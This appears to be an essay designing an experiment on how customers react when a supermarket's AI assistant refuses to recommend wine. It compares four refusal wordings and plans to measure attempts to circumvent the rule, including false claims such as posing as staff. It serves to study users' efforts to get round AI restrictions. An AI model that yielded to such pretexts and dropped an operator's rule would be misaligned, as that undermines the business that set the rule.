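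### The missing experiment

A better experiment would use people's own tasks and a rule that is harmless to break. For example, a supermarket could recruit adults who are planning a real dinner and give them a voucher to spend on its website. It would adopt the rule against recommending wine for the length of the study, so that the assistant could truthfully say who made it. The first time a customer asked for a wine, the assistant would give one of four replies at random:

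| Group | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't recommend a wine here. You can carry on adding items to your basket, and your order will be saved as you go." |
| Explained | "I can't recommend a wine here. Some people who use this service are under the legal drinking age, and I can't check who is." |
| Attributed | "I can't recommend a wine here. The supermarket that runs this service wrote that rule, and it applies to every customer who asks me." |
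| Disputed | "I can't recommend a wine here. I think that rule is too strict for a question about dinner, but I'm going to follow it." |

Each reply has 24 words and starts with the same sentence, so length couldn't explain a difference between groups. The padding in the bare reply isn't perfectly neutral, since customers might feel the assistant is changing the subject. A fifth group that saw only the opening sentence would help show how much the padding matters.

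The main outcome would be whether the customer tries to circumvent the restriction. Two people who didn't know which reply the customer had seen would sort the later messages into honest rewordings, false claims and new subjects. Counting the messages wouldn't be enough, because people often continue for ordinary reasons. In *MonitrLLM*, 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up prompt.

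The researchers could detect switching by asking participants to install a browser extension that records visits to other chatbots, but not what they type there. The extension would miss questions asked on a phone, so a short survey the next day would need to cover those.

Researchers should ask customers about satisfaction and trust only after they have finished shopping, because asking earlier could change what they do. Researchers could then check whether customers who gave low ratings were more likely to retry, switch or ignore the assistant's other suggestions.

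### How many people would it need?

The experiment would need far more people than a study of ratings, because most customers may not try to get round the rule. Nobody knows the real rate, but suppose 10% try after a bare refusal and the researchers want to detect a rise to 13% after one of the other replies.

Researchers commonly design experiments to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that if the rise is real, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, and if there is no difference, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

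n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares being compared, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 10% and 13%, the calculation is:

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

Four groups would therefore need about 7,080 people. Paying each person $2.94, as Nahar and colleagues did, would cost about $20,800 before fees and vouchers, and a real shopping trip would probably take longer than their survey.

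Nahar and colleagues had about 120 people in each group, which was enough to detect a clear difference in satisfaction. But if 10% of people would normally try to get around a rule, a study of that size would reliably detect an increase only if the share rose to about 23% or more. It would almost certainly miss the effect of a reply that raised the share to 12%.

Some of the most useful comparisons would need even larger groups:

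- If the researchers compare each of the other three replies with the bare one, they have three chances of a false alarm. A standard correction for this raises the number to about 2,360 per group.
- Lies are probably rarer than honest rewordings. Detecting a rise in lying from 2% to 3% would take about 3,820 people per group.
- The six-reply design that separates the source of the rule from the assistant's opinion would need about 10,620 people, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

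A null result from a large experiment would also be informative. If 10% of people in each of two groups of 1,770 tried to get round the rule, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a large effect. The PaperTrail experiment was too small to rule out a large effect on reliance.

### Is it right to invite people to break a rule?

The experiment gives people an opportunity to deceive a chatbot and records whether they take it. This carries little risk when a successful attempt only gets an adult a wine recommendation, but researchers couldn't safely do the same with a rule against explaining how to make a weapon. The results would therefore apply best to minor business rules, and only loosely to the restrictions that matter most for safety.

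Participants might also learn a trick they could use elsewhere. If the assistant gave in as soon as someone pretended to work for the supermarket, participants would learn that lying works. To avoid this, the assistant could keep to the rule until the end of the session and then offer every customer a recommendation.

Participants will probably behave differently if they know in advance that the study is about circumvention. The researchers could say beforehand that they are recording how people use the assistant and whether they visit other assistants, explain the full purpose afterwards, and let people withdraw their data. They should also remove names from the logs, since a shopper may be embarrassed to have lied about their job to get a wine recommendation.

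If researchers script a reply in which an AI system disputes its own restrictions, they are writing an opinion that the system may not have. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues point out that the reasons they assigned to refusals weren't reports of what was happening inside the model.

Researchers could partly solve this by asking the model many times, in neutral terms, what it thinks of the rule, and using a reply that disputes the rule only if the model usually answers that it is too strict. That wouldn't prove that the model holds an opinion, but the reply would at least match its unscripted answers. The supermarket would also have to agree to let its assistant criticise it.

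If customers liked the reply that disputes the restriction best, the results could encourage businesses to fake disagreement. Researchers could test whether customers would still favour that reply by telling them afterwards that the opinion was scripted and asking them to rate the assistant and the supermarket again.
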